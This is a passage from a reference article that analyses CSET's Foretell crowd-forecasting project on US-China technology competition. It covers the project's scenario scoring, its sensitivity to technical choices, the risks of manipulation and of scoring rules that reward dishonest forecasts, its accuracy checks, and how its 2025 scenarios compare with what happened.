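Depending on the weights, the tension score could have been anywhere from 0, with all the weight on flights near Japan, to 1.1, with all of it on visas. It couldn't have been negative, because none of its four metrics was below 0. The choice of metrics mattered at least as much as the weights. Skilled migration and remote work had one metric each. CSET used big-tech revenue as a proxy for commercial investment in AI research, although companies such as Apple and Amazon earn most of their money from things like phones and online shopping, which have little to do with research budgets. The visa score came from two forecasts, one for each possible winner of the election, and the brief doesn't explain how CSET combined them to get 1.1.

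Page and colleagues acknowledged a gap between what people can measure and what they want to know. They used several metrics for a complex predictor, and they published their data and model so that others could improve on their choices.

### Do big changes survive the technical choices?

The authors acknowledged that many of their decisions were debatable, including which algorithm to use and how to standardize the results. They considered most of these incidental because they were interested only in big changes, which "should not be sensitive to debatable technical choices".

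This mostly holds for trade. The brief's figures imply a projection of $622 billion for 2020, and CSET's later figure was $635 billion. That $13 billion difference is small next to a gap of more than $120 billion.

Remote work is a harder case because the crowd favored an open-ended answer. *Tech Jobs are Going Remote; UK Leads the Way* (Page, 2020) showed that the share of software-engineering jobs open to remote work had nearly doubled in one quarter, from 2.6 percent in early 2020 to 5.1 percent in the spring. When CSET asked about the following quarter, the crowd put a 57 percent probability on the top answer, "more than 9 percent", according to the archived question, *What percentage of software engineer job postings between July 1 and September* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2020). Turning that forecast into a single number requires assuming how far above 9 percent those forecasters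 meant. Assuming 14 percent instead of 10 percent raises the crowd's average by 2.3 points, almost half of the spring figure. Forecasts of dramatic change often fall in open-ended ranges like this one, so they may be the most sensitive to such assumptions.

The forecast behind the 5.2 covered January to March 2021 and was never scored. The day after the brief came out, CSET updated the question's graph to show that 11.6 percent of postings in the third quarter of 2020 had allowed remote work, but the correct figure was 8.4 percent. CSET later voided the question, *What percentage of software engineer job postings between January 1 and March* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2020), because it thought the error had led forecasters to guess much too high. The error came too late to affect the score in the brief.

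The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Chatfield explained in *Prediction Intervals* (1998) that models tend to forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data suggests. The statistician Rob Hyndman reported in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight, 2014) that the 95 percent intervals of the exponential smoothing models he tested may contain the true value only 71 to 87 percent of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, accurate intervals would be about 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide, and the trade score of 0.9 would fall to between 0.5 and 0.7. Shrinking every score by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking of the scenarios, but it would make the departures look less remarkable.

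### Forecasters with other motives

The method relies on forecasters acting in good faith. Someone who wanted tougher policy toward China could enter alarming forecasts to push up the tension score. Page and colleagues replied that such risks are best handled in concrete cases and don't, in the abstract, outweigh the potential benefits.

A rough calculation suggests they were right not to be alarmed about manipulation. The 2021 trade question eventually attracted 69 forecasters. If seven of them had entered the equivalent of $350 billion while the rest averaged $505 billion, the trade score would have risen from 0.9 to 1.0, but the tension score would have risen by only about 0.03, so manipulators would have to work on several metrics at once to change it much.

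Small distortions can last, though. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) experimented on 817 markets on the site Manifold. In each market, they either placed bets that moved the price up or down by five percentage points or left the price alone. The effects faded but were still visible after 60 days, and markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. Foretell averaged forecasts instead of running a market, so nobody could profit by betting against a distorted number, and many of its questions had fewer than 100 forecasters.

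Forecasters could also misreport their beliefs to win points. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the scoring rule on Foretell and similar sites sometimes rewarded dishonesty, even though the basic Brier score does not. This happens when a question can end early. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the forecasts from those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who believes 10 percent gets the best expected score by entering about 74 percent at first.

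The metrics in the October table didn't offer this opportunity because they covered fixed periods. But one of CSET's questions about friction between the Pentagon and the technology industry did. Forecasters had to predict whether the government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook during the next presidential term. A forecaster in Foretell's top 1 percent commented, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points", and added that a negative answer would probably take years to arrive, by which time the score would no longer matter to him. CSET was counting on questions like this to choose between its two leading scenarios.

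### Two uses for policymakers

Page and colleagues wanted policy analysts to use the method to narrow their disagreements to something measurable, such as the effect of an export control on American chip manufacturers, and then look for data on it.

CSET later tried this with 17 experts and policymakers who differed over whether relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley would improve. It divided them into optimists and everyone else, and compared their forecasts with those of nearly 400 Foretell users. The two groups differed most clearly on public confidence in the military, big-tech revenue and the value of big-tech defense contracts, and on all three the crowd sided with the less optimistic group. Nearly half the optimists, but none of the others, also thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship. A crowd's forecast of the sector's strength can't settle that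 disagreement. Foretell's scenario table has the same limitation, since CSET's staff decided which future a rise or fall in each predictor pointed to.

The other intended use was early warning. Two officials might disagree about whether the world is heading for the Domestic & Securitized scenario but agree on what to do if it is. Page and colleagues imagined monitoring dozens of metrics continuously, so that a large departure would prompt officials to reconsider their strategy before the change became obvious.

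A warning system of this kind needs forecasters who react quickly to news, but Foretell's scoring encouraged people to forecast on questions they knew nothing about. The site added up each person's scores relative to the crowd, and Sempere and Lawsen showed that under this rule, someone who knows nothing about a question does better by copying the crowd's average than by skipping it. People who forecast this way seldom return to update, so their old forecasts stay in the average and slow its response to new information.

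## Reception and first results (June 2020 onwards)

Most of the early praise for Foretell came from people connected with it. When the site opened in June 2020, Sempere wrote in his newsletter that he found it heartening that its forecasts might influence politicians. In his January 2021 review of the year in forecasting, *2020*, he called CSET's researchers "gratifyingly superb" at breaking large questions into ones that people could forecast. He noted in the same paragraph that he was then the site's top-ranked forecaster.

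Sempere also complained that Cultivate Labs' platform had stayed "relatively static", while sites such as Metaculus let people spread their forecasts over a continuous range. Foretell's fixed ranges had caused trouble on the remote-work question.

Press coverage was brief. CSET gave Axios an early look at the October brief, and the Axios article repeated the main finding and quoted only the brief's authors. In April 2021, The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* mentioned Foretell as a project for forecasting technological competition between the United States and China.

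Independent criticism from 2020 is hard to find. The most detailed criticism came a year after the launch, from Sempere and Lawsen, and it was not fully independent because one of them was the site's leading user.

### A 17 percent chance of conflict

By November 2020, Foretell had scored 20 questions, too few to separate skill from luck with any confidence. Pineda wrote that the site was still a long way from being able to identify superforecasters.

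*Forecasting Conflict in the South China Sea* (Page and Barker, 30 October 2020) reported that the crowd put the chance of violent conflict there in the first half of 2021 at 17 percent, or about one in a thousand per day. Ninety-one people had answered the question, which counted only shots fired with lethal intent.

Page and Barker used this daily figure to compare the forecast with an earlier one about the summer of 2020. For example, a 10 percent forecast made on 15 August for the 47 days to the end of September implied a daily risk of about 0.2 percent. Measured this way, the risk rose from June to September and fell sharply in October. Forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan also fell in October, which suggested that people really had become less worried.

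But CSET also switched to the new question, with its longer period, in October. Someone who answers 10 percent for both a 47-day and a 181-day period appears to cut the daily risk almost fourfold without having changed their mind about China. Page and Barker recognized this problem and hoped that a few more months of data would settle it. The site also accepted only whole percentages, so with ten days left on a question, the lowest forecast above zero was 1 percent, or one in a thousand per day. That was as high as the daily risk for 2021.

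No such shooting happened in the first half of 2021. The final forecast from the crowd of 116 forecasters was 11 percent, according to the archived question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese military or other maritime security forces fire upon another* (2020). That earns a Brier score of 0.02, which looks excellent, though a forecast of 1 percent would have scored better.

One quiet half-year can't show whether 11 percent was too high. The crowd's final forecast for the second half of 2021 was 14 percent on a later version of the question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese military or other maritime security forces fire upon another* (2021). If both forecasts were exactly right, there would still be about a 77 percent chance of a whole year without a shooting, so testing forecasts of rare events takes many such questions.

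### The March 2021 accuracy check

Trends in trade, hiring and research gave CSET more data to assess. On 23 March 2021 CSET published a check of the 16 metrics with known results, comparing the crowd's forecasts with the historical projections and using trend departure as the common scale. In the table, a negative number means a value below the projection. A result counts as a tie if the two errors differ by less than 0.1.

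| Metric | Actual departure | Crowd's forecast | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote software-engineering jobs | 1.6 | 1.7 | Crowd |
| O-1 visas for Chinese nationals | −1.5 | −0.7 | Crowd |
| News articles on privacy and security | 1.0 | 0.7 | Crowd |
| AI publications per job posting | −0.9 | −0.5 | Crowd |
| Americans' unfavorable views of China | 0.6 | 0.4 | Crowd |
| US-China trade | −0.5 | −0.8 | Crowd |
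| Negative coverage of facial recognition | −0.5 | 0.1 | Tie |
| Pentagon AI grants | −0.3 | 0.0 | Tie |
| Funding for facial-recognition companies | −0.4 | 0.0 | Tie |
| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | Crowd |
| Funding for private technology companies | −0.3 | 0.2 | Projection |
| Pentagon AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.5 | Crowd |
| Jobs requiring machine-learning skills | −0.2 | −0.2 | Crowd |
| Big-tech revenue | −0.1 | −0.1 | Tie |
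| Funding for startups | 0.0 | 0.1 | Tie |
| Computer-vision share of papers | 0.0 | −0.2 | Projection |

The crowd beat the projections nine times, lost twice and tied five times. Its average error was 0.28, against 0.54 for the projections. About two-thirds of its lead came from the first three metrics in the table.

The results were also encouraging for an early-warning system. Twelve of the metrics passed CSET's arbitrary 0.3 threshold for a departure from trend, and the crowd's forecasts would have flagged eight of them in the right direction and raised no false alarm on the other four. But the crowd missed declines in funding for facial recognition and in controversy about it, and expected only about half of the fall in Chinese visas.

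CSET published a second version of the check on its own website, with different numbers. In this version, the crowd had eight wins and three losses, with an average error of 0.34. CSET gave the projections' average error as 0.56 in one place and 0.55 in another. It also reported that Pentagon spending on AI contracts was below the projection, when the crowd had expected it to be above. In the table above, this spending was above the projection, as the crowd had expected. Reversing that result would turn a win into a loss, which probably explains the different count, but CSET didn't explain it in either version.

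That one metric matters because the sample is so small. CSET wrote in both versions that the crowd did "significantly" better, but reported no statistical test. A simple test, devised for this reference, is to ignore the ties and treat each of the other 11 metrics as a coin toss, as it would be if the crowd and the projection were equally good. The crowd would then win at least nine about 3 percent of the time and at least eight about 11 percent of the time, so nine wins would be fairly strong evidence of skill and eight would be weak evidence.

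Even these figures are too favorable, because the metrics weren't independent. Three of the nine wins were for AI publications, machine-learning jobs and a ratio of publications to job postings. The pandemic also affected many of the metrics at once.

CSET warned that the sample was small and that the questions covered periods of different lengths. Some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters might have looked up early data. For the questions where this risk seemed greatest, CSET recalculated the crowd's forecasts from an earlier date and found no material difference. It planned to close future questions before the forecast period began.

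The projections were also fairly easy to beat in a year when a pandemic broke many trends. For 2020 trade, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the projection was $635 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion, almost the same as in 2019, so repeating the previous year's number would have been more accurate than either. For 2021 trade, the projection was much more accurate than the crowd, whose average forecast of $524 billion, recorded by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, was more than $115 billion too low.

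The check suggests that, in an unusual year, volunteers who followed the news forecast better than a formula that used only past values. It can't show that they would do so in calmer years, or that they were better than specialists.

### Would the forecasts change a decision?

Eli Lifland, one of the teammates with whom Sempere debated Foretell questions, later argued that accuracy was only part of the problem. He knew of few cases in which a crowd forecast had affected an important decision. He wrote that this requires questions whose answers would change the decision, forecasts good enough to trust, and decision-makers willing to use them. He doubted that unwillingness was the main obstacle among organizations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as cost-effectively as possible. Some of these organizations had wanted forecasts but received little they could use.

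Lifland blamed the incentives that forecasting sites give their users. Leaderboards usually count all questions about equally, so people do best by spending a little time on many of them, even though an important question might deserve days of research. Competition also discourages people from explaining their reasoning. Lifland noticed that when he shared his, the crowd moved toward his forecast and he lost his advantage.

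His examples of failure came from other sites, and he mentioned Foretell mainly to credit it with focusing on one important area and letting people work in teams. But his rule of thumb was that crowds were most useful where past data were scarce, since statistical methods could already handle questions with plenty of data. That counts against Foretell's design, which depended on metrics with past data. In the March check, the crowd improved on the formula for about half the metrics, which partly answers this objection.

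Lifland also cited CSET's trial on the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, which opened on Foretell in August 2021, as one way to find questions that matter. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes how CSET let people with a professional interest in the subject shape the questions. CSET asked them what a better or worse relationship between the two would look like, and what would most likely cause it. It used their answers to draw up six factors, such as employee protests and Chinese military aggression, and two measures of the relationship itself, contracts and access to talent. It then chose 19 metrics to represent them.

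The 17 participants included current or former staff of the Pentagon, Google and OpenAI, along with CSET's own Catherine Aiken. Ten expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. Some of their forecasts, next to the crowd's, were:

| Forecast | Optimists | Others | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee protest at a big technology company over Pentagon work, within a year | 38% | 56% | 25% |
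| US acknowledges a lethal strike by an autonomous drone, within a year | 7% | 16% | 17% |
| China seizes a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea, within six months | 13% | 21% | 8% |
| Annual big-tech revenue by mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Annual Pentagon contracts with big tech by mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The optimists' forecasts about protests could help explain their outlook. They expected fewer protests than the others did, and most participants thought protests would harm the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Forecasts about Chinese aggression could not explain the optimism in the same way. Most participants thought aggression would bring the two closer together, but the optimists gave a lower chance of a Chinese seizure than the others did.

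The trial met Lifland's first condition better than the launch questions had, because the people who might use the answers helped decide what to ask. It did not show that the answers changed anyone's mind. Page suggested that participants whose forecasts were far from the rest should reconsider them, but he reported no second survey of whether they had. He called the study a proof of concept and noted that it left out hard-to-measure factors, such as the Pentagon's culture and the regulation of AI.

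The statistical evidence was weak too. The two groups differed significantly on three of the 19 metrics, and chance alone would produce about one such difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. The crowd's higher number for fundraising by technology companies may have reflected fresher information rather than better judgment, because the crowd had seen a quarter of data that wasn't available when the participants made their forecasts.

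The trial also did not test whether the crowd was accurate enough to be the arbiter, since many of its forecasts ran to 2023 or 2024. Readers can now check one of these, on big-tech revenue, against the companies' quarterly filings, which total about $1.7 trillion for the year to mid-2024. The crowd had sided with the group that proved closer, but its own forecast was about a third too high.

The wider dispute about whether forecasting is useful continued for years. A former top forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued in the essay *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that heavy spending on forecasting had produced no clear examples of better decisions. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, replied that forecasts had informed very important decisions but that many of the details were confidential. Both had a stake in the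 answer, and outsiders cannot assess confidential successes.

### INFER and RAND

In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger program to support US government decisions. According to CSET, the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran INFER with Cultivate Labs. Open Philanthropy provided the seed money for the Maryland program. In 2024 INFER moved to RAND, a policy research organization, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) announced the new name.

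Crowd forecasting still had supporters in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists proposal *Collaborative Intelligence* urged an incoming administration to resume work on it for intelligence analysis, and suggested RAND's program as one possible developer of a new pilot. In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make the program the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND 2025).

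By 2026 the program had ended, leaving a read-only archive. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which it scored 298.

### The 2025 scenarios in hindsight

The year that CSET's three scenarios described has now passed. The following comparison is this reference's own and uses four of the early metrics.

US imports from China fell from $100.8 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to between $60 billion and $72 billion a year later, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the value of US imports from China*, which used Census Bureau figures. Exports to China fell from $33.9 billion to between $22 billion and $26 billion, according to its *What will be the value of US exports to China*. Total trade therefore fell by 27 to 39 percent, which fits the two scenarios with rising tensions.

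Japan's defense ministry counted 675 responses to Chinese aircraft near Japan in the year to March 2020 and 464 in the year to March 2025. CSET treated more flights as a sign of rising US-China tensions, so by this metric the decline suggested that tensions had eased.

The conflict monitor ACLED described collisions, harassment and a sharp increase in Chinese military activity in the South China Sea in 2026, but classed China's tactics as just short of open armed conflict. Foretell's question about shooting there excluded ramming and water cannons, so it would not have counted much of this pressure.

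The five big tech companies' combined revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, according to their annual reports. AI also attracted enormous private investment over that period, whereas in Domestic & Securitized, private money for AI startups dries up.

The Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario, which combines an AI boom with growing rivalry, best fits what happened. Page and colleagues had considered it one of the two most likely scenarios in October 2020. They deserve only modest credit for this, since picking two of the three scenarios at random would have included the right one two times out of three. The trade metric would also have misled anyone who checked it in 2021, when trade was almost back on its old trend.
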